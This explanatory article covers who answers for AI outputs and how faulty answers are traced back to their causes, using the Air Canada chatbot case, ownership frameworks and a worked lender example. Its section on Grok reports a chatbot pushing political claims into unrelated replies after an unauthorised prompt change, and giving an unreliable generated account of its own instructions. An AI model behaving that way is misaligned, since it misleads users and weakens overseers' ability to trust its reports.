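# Accountability to users for AI outputs: naming owners and tracing failures to training data

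## What does it mean to be accountable to a user for an AI output?

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In artificial intelligence, this duty falls on the people and organisations that build AI systems or put them to use. It matters most when a system produces an aberrant output, one that departs from the system's purpose, such as a false statement or a harmful act. Political scientists and philosophers have studied who owes an account of such an output, and to whom. Machine-learning researchers have worked on the separate problem of tracing the output to its causes in how the system was made.

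In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out claims after travel, so Air Canada refused the refund. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) starts from the same case to ask whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer.

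The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's false statement without determining what had caused it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of program the chatbot was. The error could have come from an outdated help page, a badly written rule or a pattern picked up from other airlines' policies, and Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the money in each case.

### Actor and forum

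In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences as a result. This definition has since shaped much of the writing on algorithms.

Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, with parliaments, courts and audit offices as their forums. He requires only that consequences be possible, since that possibility separates an actor who must answer from one who is merely handing out information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish but can still obtain redress. Transparency alone is not accountability on this definition, because a developer can publish a long document about its model without giving anyone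 in particular the right to question the developer.

Users are a weak forum in this scheme. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that people who have been harmed deserve a place in the forum, along with those who act for them, such as lawyers, advocacy groups, regulators and journalists. Moffatt could complain to Air Canada but could not make it pay without a tribunal. Bovens left open whether panels of citizens and clients amount to full accountability, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction.

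Accountability is easy to confuse with causal responsibility, blame and legal liability. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Blame also requires fault, meaning that the person did wrong and the wrong led to the harm. Legal liability is a duty in law to compensate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often conflate it with responsibility in general. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liable parties, who step forward to compensate, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer. In Moffatt's case the chatbot's statement caused the loss, and Air Canada was both accountable and liable. It is unknown whether any employee deserved blame.

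Philosophers disagree about whether an actor can be accountable without being responsible. On one prominent view, it makes no sense to demand an account from someone who isn't responsible. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, contrasts this with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact has done. Nissenbaum's view suits AI outputs better, because it lets a user demand an answer from a company before anyone has worked out whose fault the output was.

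### What a user may be owed

Lechterman holds that people whom an AI system treats badly are entitled to an account and to redress. In the university lecture *Responsible AI by Design*, Rudzicz (2025) asks for a named owner who makes decisions, records the reasons, fixes problems and provides redress. Based on these and similar demands, a user may be owed an explanation, a correction, redress, and a change that prevents the failure from recurring after a faulty output.

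Correcting an output, providing redress and preventing a repeat require different amounts of knowledge. Air Canada could correct its chatbot's answer to Moffatt by checking it against the published policy, and provide redress by paying the difference in fare, without understanding how the chatbot worked. Preventing a repeat is harder. The airline could simply switch the chatbot off, but to repair it with any confidence, someone would have to know what had gone wrong inside it.

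The airline might explain its own conduct, including why it put the chatbot on its site, how it tested it, and who checked its answers. Or it might explain the output by showing what led the program to produce that sentence. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) warns against explaining outputs with after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect how a system reached its result, and adds that a wrong explanation can be worse than none. A chatbot's own account of its mistake may be such a rationalisation, because it is more generated text and nothing guarantees that it describes the process behind the earlier answer.

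### Four barriers and their replies

Nissenbaum argued in a 1996 essay that computing was eroding accountability, and she identified four barriers to it. In 2022, she, Cooper and colleagues applied those barriers to machine learning.

The barrier of many hands arises because so many people contribute to a system that no one can easily say whose work led to a harm. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group collects the data, another trains a general model, and a third company adapts that model and offers it to customers. Cooper and colleagues argue that many or all of these contributors could be held accountable, and they propose standards of care and audits at each stage so that a harm can be traced to the stage where it began. Bovens's shortcut is to hold the organisation itself to account and leave it to sort out who did what. This works well inside one company, but it does not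 settle how to divide the duty between a provider, which develops a model, and a deployer, which uses the model with its own customers.

Nissenbaum's second barrier, "bugs", is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is accountable. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning than it was for the software of 1996, because a statistical model always makes some mistakes. If a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time, its developers can call each missed tumour an expected error. But which errors count as unavoidable depends on professional norms, which change. As debugging tools improved, some errors once considered inevitable came to count as negligence. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers could likewise have written off discrimination by algorithms as an inherent flaw, but many developed training methods to reduce it.

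People can also blame the computer. A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), reads that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Companies have let computers make such decisions anyway, and Air Canada, in its argument about a separate legal entity, came close to claiming that a computer can be held accountable. Nissenbaum compares the computer to the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing, and no one blames it. Cooper and colleagues extend the point to developers who say that a model performed within its guaranteed margin of error, since people chose to accept that margin.

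The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for harm in their terms of service. The main proposed remedy is strict liability, a legal rule that makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour placing it on those best able to prevent the harm, so that victims do not bear the losses from bad luck.

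### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to identify a responsible person who may well exist. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the more radical claim that for some machines there is no such person.

Matthias argues that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they could control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. But a machine that learns changes its own rules while in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have foreseen or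 prevented this. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

The main reply to Matthias is that he treats several kinds of responsibility as one. He says that he will mostly not distinguish moral responsibility from legal liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. On their reading, Matthias described the culpability gap, which is the risk that no human can fairly be blamed. That risk may be real, but someone might still be asked to explain what happened or to pay compensation.

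Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling elevators of this type if it failed to advertise the dangers properly. Similar reasoning could apply to Air Canada, which could not foresee every sentence its chatbot would produce but did control the decision to put it in front of customers. Matthias's argument from learning in use is also weaker for today's language models, because their internal settings normally stay fixed between updates. Developers can test the same model that people will use, although no set of tests covers everything a user might type.

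### Does accountability require tracing?

Some definitions of accountability seem to require a known cause. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, wrote that it involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Lechterman gives a practical reason to require one, arguing that an AI system cannot realistically be accountable to anyone else if it is not accountable to its own designers and operators. A company that cannot find out why its system failed can tell users little about the failure.

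The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, took a different position in 2017. The third of seven principles in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* holds institutions answerable for what their algorithms decide, including when nobody can give a detailed explanation of how a result came about. This concession covers only detailed explanations. Other principles encourage explanations of specific decisions, and call for a description of how the training data were collected and for records that auditors can examine when they suspect harm. The ACM's 2022 successor statement, written chiefly by Baeza-Yates and Matthews, kept the principle and extended it to the entire system as deployed. It also states that an organisation that detects a problem should document how it will fix it and under what conditions it would suspend the system.

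Courts and regulators have tended to side with the ACM. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a Munich court held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that connected two publishers to scams, a connection found in none of the cited sources. The publishers were harmed, not the search engine's users, but Heaton reports that the court relied on Google having built the system and offered it to users. That reasoning required no finding about how the model had produced the false connection. New Zealand's Commerce Commission took a similar position in guidance issued in November 2026. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), a business can be responsible when its chatbot promises a refund policy that does not exist, even if it bought the chatbot from an outside provider.

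Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which cause is at issue. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did have to assign causality, as Olsen requires, by finding that the chatbot made the statement and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. A copy of the conversation is good evidence for that. Why the chatbot made the statement is a separate question, and an organisation can owe redress before it is answered. Tracing matters more for explaining the output and preventing similar ones.

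### How a model is made

How far anyone can trace an output depends on how developers make the model. A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Large models have many billions of them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, a program repeatedly picks a token using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text.

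The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. In pretraining, the longest stage, a training program runs the model over an enormous collection of text and compares each prediction with the token that comes next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, 0.5 gives about 0.7, and 1 gives zero.

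The program then calculates the gradient, which states for each parameter how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Each step usually averages the gradient over many passages at once, and pretraining repeats the step a great many times.

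Two further stages turn the result into something like a chatbot. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. The signal may come from a second model trained on people's ratings or from an automatic check for correctness. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

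In the simplest version of this procedure, the finished parameters equal the random starting values minus the sum of all the steps. Developers keep the total, but they can't tell from it which passage contributed what, just as they couldn't tell from the number 17 which numbers were added to reach it. The steps also depend on one another, because the program calculates each gradient using the parameters that the earlier steps produced. Matthias observed in 2004 that neural networks contain no "list" or "catalog" of what they have learned, and that people can only infer it from the network's behaviour.

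When a model tells a customer about a refund, it computes the answer from parameters shaped by millions of documents together, rather than looking up a stored passage that a developer could later retrieve. After reinforcement learning, there may be no source document to find, because the model itself generated some of the text that shaped it. Developers can link an output to a source only by building that link outside the parameters, either by keeping records during training or by estimating afterwards how much each example mattered.

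## Who can be named as the owner of an AI system's outputs?

The owner of an AI system is the named person or team that must answer for the system, or for one part of it, and can change it. An organisation can name an owner before the system produces any output, and without understanding the model's parameters. The power to change the system matters as much as the duty to answer for it, because a manager who cannot switch off a faulty chatbot can do little more than apologise to the customer.

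### Who decides what along the supply chain

Several parties usually contribute to one output, and each controls different decisions. A data supplier chooses which documents or records to collect, how to clean and label them, and on what terms to sell them. A model provider selects from this data, designs, trains and tests the model, and decides when to release new versions and withdraw old ones. A fine-tuner, which may be a specialist firm, picks the examples used to train the model further, such as past answers to questions about loans. The deployer decides whether to use the model, what to use it for, which documents and software to connect it to, and what to tell customers about it. The operator is the employee who runs the system day to day and may have the power to approve or override its outputs.

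One organisation can hold several of these positions. A bank that trains a model and offers it to its own customers is both provider and deployer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or payment software. It adds platform and tool suppliers to the chain because an agent's mistake may begin in a tool that neither the model provider nor the deployer built.

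Nobody along this chain can fix every fault. If a lender's chatbot misquotes a fee because the lender connected it to an old price list, the lender can replace the list in minutes. If the wrong fee comes from the model's parameters, the lender can add an instruction or block the topic, but only a company with access to the parameters can retrain the model, and that company doesn't know what the lender charges.

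British financial firms rely on outside suppliers most for their most important AI systems. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (Turner, 2026) reports that third-party products made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of those they rated highly material, up from 35% two years before. About a third of respondents said poor visibility into external systems constrained their use of them. IMDA advises deployers to specify in their contracts each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier reveals too little about its agent, IMDA suggests looking for an alternative or giving the agent less to do.

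A user still needs one party to approach first, and the deployer is the best candidate because it chose the system and its task and is usually the only party the user has dealt with. The deployer can then pursue its suppliers under its own contracts, as Air Canada could have done if an outside company had built its chatbot.

### Four owners and four powers

A deployer usually divides ownership among business, technical, data and risk owners. The business owner decides what the system is for and answers to customers for the results. The technical owner maintains the model version, its instructions and the software around it. The data owner answers for the accuracy and proper use of the information the system draws on. The risk owner sets limits on how often and how badly the system may fail, and checks that colleagues keep to them.

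When an output goes wrong, these people need four powers between them. One is the power to pause the system, or one of its functions, while others investigate. Pausing is easier if the organisation can still do the work without AI. A second is the power to roll the system back to an earlier version of the model, the instructions or the documents. This works only if the earlier version still exists, and a deployer that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to keep it available.

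An engineer may fix a chatbot's answer for future customers without anyone telling the person who relied on the old one. An owner therefore needs the authority to contact that person and correct the error. To provide compensation, the owner also needs a budget and permission to spend it without waiting for a court ruling.

According to IMDA, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the application meets a real need and has proper human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The AI Factory, the team that built the application, maintains its prompts and safeguards and monitors the underlying model for changes. Specialists must check each draft before anyone relies on it. Nobody is specifically responsible for compensating people,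 which is reasonable for internal drafts but would not be for a system that the public uses.

### An example: a lender's loan assistant

Imagine a lender that puts a loan assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions, collects documents from applicants and drafts a recommendation on each application, which a loan officer approves or rejects. The lender rents the underlying model from a provider, and a specialist firm has fine-tuned it on the lender's past conversations with customers. The lender could fill in its ownership table like this:

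| Owner | Post held | Answers for | Can do without further permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Head of personal lending | The assistant's purpose and what it tells customers | Pause the assistant, correct a statement to a customer, pay up to £5,000 per customer |
| Technical | Lead engineer for the assistant | Model version, instructions and connected software | Pause any function, roll back to the last approved version |
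| Data | Head of product information | Fee and policy documents, and the old conversations behind the fine-tuning | Correct or withdraw a document, bar a dataset from further training |
| Risk | Chief risk officer | Limits on errors and unfair refusals, and tests before release | Pause the assistant, refuse to let it restart |

A customer who still owes £9,000 on a loan asks the assistant whether she can repay it early without a charge, and it tells her she can. Her contract sets a 2% fee for early repayment, so the lender charges her £180 when she repays, and she complains.

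The head of personal lending refunds the £180 the same day. The lead engineer turns off answers about early repayment, searches the stored conversations and finds that 40 customers received the same false statement. Eleven of them, including the woman who complained, have already repaid. If their balances averaged £9,000, the refunds total £1,980. The other 29 get a letter with the correct terms. The head of product information checks the fee document and finds it accurate. She suspects the old conversations, some of which date from years when the lender charged no such fee, but she cannot prove it. The chief risk officer lets the assistant answer questions about early repayment again once it copies the fee from the customer's contract and has passed new tests.

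The lender may never learn for certain where the false statement came from, but its customers have their money because four people knew what they were allowed to do.

A table like this can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If the provider replaces the model, the lead engineer loses the power to roll back unless the contract lets the lender stay on a fixed version. If the head of personal lending resigns, complaints may go to an unread inbox. The lender therefore needs a deputy for each owner and a named contact at each supplier, with an agreed reply time.

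### What the frameworks ask for

The best-known general framework in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Under Govern 2, organisations should make sure that the right teams and individuals are "empowered, responsible, and trained" for managing AI risks. They should document roles and lines of communication (Govern 2.1), train their staff and partners (2.2), and have executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about risk (2.3). NIST comes closest to calling for a named owner in its explanatory notes. As worded in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-2.3*, these call for "a specific team and individual" to be responsible for managing AI risk.

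ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign "roles, responsibilities and authorities" and make them known, so a company that assigns responsibilities without authorities meets only part of the clause. The guidance in B.3.2 deals with AI roles in particular. NIST's table comparing the two frameworks matches both passages with Govern 2.1. But a company could follow both NIST and ISO without telling users who the owners are.

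Financial regulators go further and attach duties to individuals. The United Kingdom introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the banking crisis, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a rule breach in their area. No senior manager role is specific to AI, so responsibility for an AI system falls to whoever runs the relevant area, and often to the executive in charge of operations and technology.

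Opinion has shifted on whether the existing regime is sufficient. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that firms and others who responded to the regulators' discussion paper on AI thought it was. According to the law firm HFW, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI, and asked the FCA for guidance on the accountability of senior managers. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among their three main subjects. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

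Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that under the FCA's November guidance on AI agents, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has and how they would control it under stress. They should also prepare for customers who use their own agents, by working out what a customer has allowed an agent to do and how the customer can get help if it goes wrong.

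These rules make a named person responsible for every AI system in a British bank, though that person is often several levels senior to anyone who could repair it. What counts as a reasonable step remains largely untested. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* quotes David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, as telling the Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, but notes that no enforcement case has yet set a precedent.

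### A human sponsor for every agent

Agents make ownership harder to track because employees can create them quickly and forget about them. An agent may keep its access to customer files long after its project has ended. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which other software can verify, and listing all agents in a central system. The organisation should link each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and record whether the agent was acting by itself or on someone's behalf.

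That leaves some room for evasion. A supervising agent cannot be held accountable, so the link must eventually lead to a person. Naming a department only partly tells a customer who will fix a mistake.

Microsoft is stricter in Entra Agent ID, its service for managing agents' identities. It separates owners, who handle an agent's set-up and credentials, from sponsors, who answer for its purpose and decide whether to keep it. The owners correspond to technical owners in the lender's table, and the sponsors to business owners. Each agent identity must have a human sponsor from the moment it is created (Microsoft, *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*). If the sponsor leaves the organisation, the software passes the role to the sponsor's manager (Microsoft, *Manage agent identities in your organization*).

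Automatic transfer prevents an agent from having no sponsor, but the new sponsor may know nothing about the agent. The software company Simform raises a similar concern about new agents. Sponsorship goes by default to whoever created the agent, and a junior analyst who builds one may have no authority over the business process it serves. A compulsory form field ensures that a sponsor is named, but the organisation still has to check that it is the right one.

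The Bank of England and FCA survey suggests that firms have adopted AI policies faster than they have put them into practice. Of the 105 firms that answered its detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, though only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Turner reports that 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Without monitoring, a firm's sponsor may first learn of a problem from a customer complaint.

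### One name or many?

Practitioners disagree about whether a system should have a single owner. The consultancy RockCyber argues that it should, and calls a committee "with nine names on it" the most common failure in AI governance. It says committees are useful for advice, but that when everyone owns a risk, nobody bears the consequences if it goes wrong.

Naming a single owner has several advantages. During an incident, somebody has to decide within minutes whether to stop the system, and a group that must first agree on who may decide will lose time while the system continues to mislead customers. A sole owner also cannot shift responsibility to a colleague. Users benefit too, because they can complain to one person without learning how the company divides its work. Bovens calls this pattern hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top answers for everyone below, regardless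 of who made the mistake.

Defenders of distributed accountability reply that a single owner rarely knows or controls enough. The head of personal lending did not choose the model's training data and could not judge them. If she alone answers for the assistant, the fine-tuning firm and the model provider have less reason to take care, and she has a reason to hide faults that she cannot fix. Cooper and colleagues instead favour having the people at every stage answer for their own part. Bovens calls this individual accountability. It is fairer, since people answer only for what they did, but it faces the barrier of many hands, which is the difficulty of establishing who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome.

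Within one organisation, both sides can get most of what they want. A single business owner answers to users and can stop the system. The technical, data and risk owners have written duties to her, so she can demand an explanation from the lead engineer, just as users can from her. She does not need to understand the training data if someone who does must answer her by a set deadline. IMDA's "chains of accountability" come close to this arrangement.

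Naming a single owner is harder when the chain crosses organisations. The head of personal lending can demand from the model provider only what the contract allows, and a small lender has little power to negotiate with a company that serves millions of customers. The case for distributed accountability is stronger here because no single owner has authority over the whole chain. A named owner at the lender can make sure the customer gets her refund but cannot make the provider improve its model.

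### Does naming a person change what they do?

All of these arrangements assume that people take more care when they know they will be held accountable. Psychologists have tested this assumption on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checks. This bias leads people to miss problems that the aid did not flag (errors of omission) or to follow the aid's advice when better evidence contradicts it (errors of commission).

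In an experiment described by Aviation Today (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor a flight in a simple simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the flight instruments.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers tried to reduce such errors by making students answer for their performance. They varied what the students were accountable for and included a comparison group that was not accountable. Automation bias fell among students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that a lender should hold its loan officers accountable for sound decisions and be wary of judging them by how many applications they process.

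Professional pilots were less responsive to accountability. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern, computerised aircraft fly simulated flights, and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. When they reanalysed the data, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation had checked it more often and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier report on the project, also singled out people who perceived themselves as accountable.

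The result for pilots can be explained in more than one way. Pilots already work under licences, inspections and the risk of dying in a crash, so an experimenter's request to justify themselves may have added little. Nobody assigned the pilots to feel accountable, so careful people may simply be more likely both to feel that way and to check their instruments. The link between feeling accountable and checking is therefore weaker evidence than an instruction that made pilots check more would be.

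In a more recent experiment with an AI-based decision aid, people who learned about the system's errors checked its advice more thoroughly. Telling people they were responsible did not have this effect, although the researchers had expected it to. The lender may therefore improve a loan officer's judgement more by giving her a page of the assistant's typical mistakes than by reminding her that she is accountable.

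Little of the research on accountability concerns people who work with machines, as Wilkins notes in a thesis at Arizona State University. These experiments also tested operators at a screen, so they cannot show whether a chief risk officer named in an ownership table will pay for better testing, which may be the more important effect. The UK's regime for senior managers should offer some evidence after ten years, but its effect on conduct is hard to isolate because it began alongside many other reforms.

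### When the named person has no control

Naming a person can also make accountability worse by misplacing blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that some human operators take the blame for an automated system's failure even though they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

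One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the plane and did not recover. Many accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish draws attention to the automation, which did most of the flying in normal conditions, left pilots with little practice, and handed them control when flying was hardest.

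The lender's loan officers could end up in the same position. An officer who must review 210 recommendations in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each. If the assistant recommends an unfair refusal and she approves it, the log will record her approval but not her workload. The lender can then say, accurately, that a human made the final decision.

This also helps explain why accountability worked in the simulator. The students could check the aid against reliable instruments, so those who took more care could do better. An officer with two minutes and no access to the applicant's full file cannot improve much by taking more care. Before an organisation makes somebody accountable for an output, it should ask what that person could have done differently.

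IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A very low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without thought, or that the agent is usually right. To tell which, the lender should add some deliberately faulty recommendations to the queue and count how many the officers catch. If they catch few, the lender should change the officers' job before it disciplines anyone.

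Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, decided in advance where human review was realistic. It scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk by how much harm an error would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could check each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security. A lender could likewise let its assistant answer questions about opening hours on its own and leave every loan refusal to an officer who has enough time to read the file.

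Owners higher up also need authority that matches their responsibility. Microsoft's sponsors answer for an agent's purpose but have no technical access to it, and Simform points out that the technical owners, who could change its settings, are optional. If an organisation names only the compulsory sponsor, that person may have to answer for an agent without having an engineer to call. The European Union's AI Act prohibits this kind of mismatch for high-risk systems by requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

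A company can use a drill to test whether its named owners have the authority to act. On an ordinary working day, it asks the head of personal lending to take the loan assistant offline, restore last month's version and refund an imaginary customer, and times how long she takes. If she needs the chief operating officer's permission to take the assistant offline, he owns that decision and the table should list his name beside it.

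## What records lead from an output back to its cause?

The lender refunded its customers without learning why the loan assistant had told 40 of them that early repayment was free. To find the cause, it needs records of what went into those answers. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that data can shape an answer either by determining the model's parameters during training or by entering the model as input along with the question. Many faults come from the input. These are easier to find than faults from training, because the deployer holds most of the records and can repeat a request with one element changed.

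### Tracing one complaint

When the woman with the £9,000 loan typed her question, the lender's software put a system prompt before it, containing standing instructions that go with every conversation. A search program added passages from the lender's fee documents. The assistant could also make tool calls, which are requests to other software such as the database of loan balances. The error could have come from any of these or from the model itself.

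| Step | Record needed | Who holds it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Full text of question and answer, time, settings for random choice | Lender | Ask the same thing in other words |
| System prompt | Version in force that day | Lender | Replay with an earlier version, or none |
| Retrieved documents | Passages the model received, with their versions | Lender | Replay with the correct passage inserted |
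| Tool calls | Each request and the reply | Lender and software suppliers | Replay with a corrected reply |
| Model version | Exact version identifier | Lender has the identifier, provider has the model | Replay on the earlier version |
| Fine-tuning set | Examples and training settings | Fine-tuning firm | Replay on the model before fine-tuning, then retrain without the suspect examples |
| Pretraining corpus | Documents and their order | Provider | Estimate influence, or search for matching text |

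The lead engineer first resends the logged request unchanged. One replay proves little, because the model picks tokens partly at random, so the engineer runs many. If, say, 61 of 100 replays give the false answer, the engineer then changes one element at a time and checks whether that rate changes.

Rewording the question or removing the system prompt makes no real difference. The engineer finds in the log that the search program supplied the right passage, including the 2% fee, so the model's answer contradicted a document it had been given. The only tool call returned the correct balance. The version identifier matches the model that the lender approved, which rules out a silent update if the provider changes the identifier whenever it changes the model. Deployers can't assume that providers do this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual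 scoring of what AI developers disclose, found that at least six of 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, published no protocol for versioning their models.

Training is the remaining possible cause. The engineer sends the same request, with the same prompt and passage, to the provider's model as it stood before fine-tuning, and gets the false answer twice in 100 tries, so pretraining alone cannot explain the error. The fine-tuning firm then repeats the fine-tuning without the conversations from the years when the lender charged no fee, and the rate falls to 3 in 100. As a control, the firm also repeats it once with an equal number of other conversations removed instead, and the rate stays near 60 in 100.

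This is good evidence that the old conversations caused most of the false answers, but it only links those answers to a group of several thousand conversations, not to any particular one. If the model had made the same mistake before fine-tuning, the lender would have had no further test to run, because only the provider has the pretraining corpus and retraining a large model costs far too much to settle one complaint.

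Changing one element at a time can mislead. Suppose the system prompt had also contained a careless line about repaying "at any time at no cost", and that either this line or the old conversations were enough to produce the error. If the engineer removed only one at a time, the error would remain, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither caused it. Testing combinations avoids this mistake. Four input elements, each in its original or changed form, make 16 combinations, or 1,600 requests at 100 replays each, which is affordable for a chatbot. Rare errors need more replays. If an error occurs in 1% of answers, 300 replays still have about a 5% chance of missing it.

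An answer can be traced to its cause only if the lender's software recorded the inputs when it gave the answer. The fee document may have changed since the model received a passage from it in March. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, so a borrower who relies on an answer a year later may find that nobody can reproduce it.

### Grok's changed instructions

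In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt on 14 May that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) adds that the change bypassed xAI's review process and that xAI did not disclose who made it.

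The explanation is plausible because the replies kept returning to one subject whatever people had asked, which fits an added instruction better than a pattern learned from training data. Running the same questions with the old and new prompts would have tested it within minutes, but outsiders could not do this because xAI did not disclose the altered wording. When users asked Grok, it generated a supposed instruction to treat the claims as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cautions that a chatbot's account of its own prompt is unreliable. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode that February.

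xAI promised tighter reviews, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts. xAI now keeps a public collection of them on GitHub, a site where developers share code and its revision history. This was a real improvement, and two months later it proved incomplete. In July Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI again blamed wording in the system prompt. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find that wording anywhere in the published history. He blamed the fact that xAI copied prompts to the site by hand, and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

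The public history worked as intended for another fault that July, when Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison could point to the exact line xAI had added, which required answers to come from "independent analysis". Readers could see the repair, but they still had to take xAI's word that the published prompt was the one in use.

### Records that developers can keep

The lender's trace succeeded because the fine-tuning firm had kept the old conversations, their dates and its training settings. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that infer an output's source afterward from those that place identifiers in the data or the model beforehand. Keeping data provenance, a record of where data came from and how it was changed, is also done beforehand. Developers have several tools for this, and each can prove only a fairly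 narrow claim.

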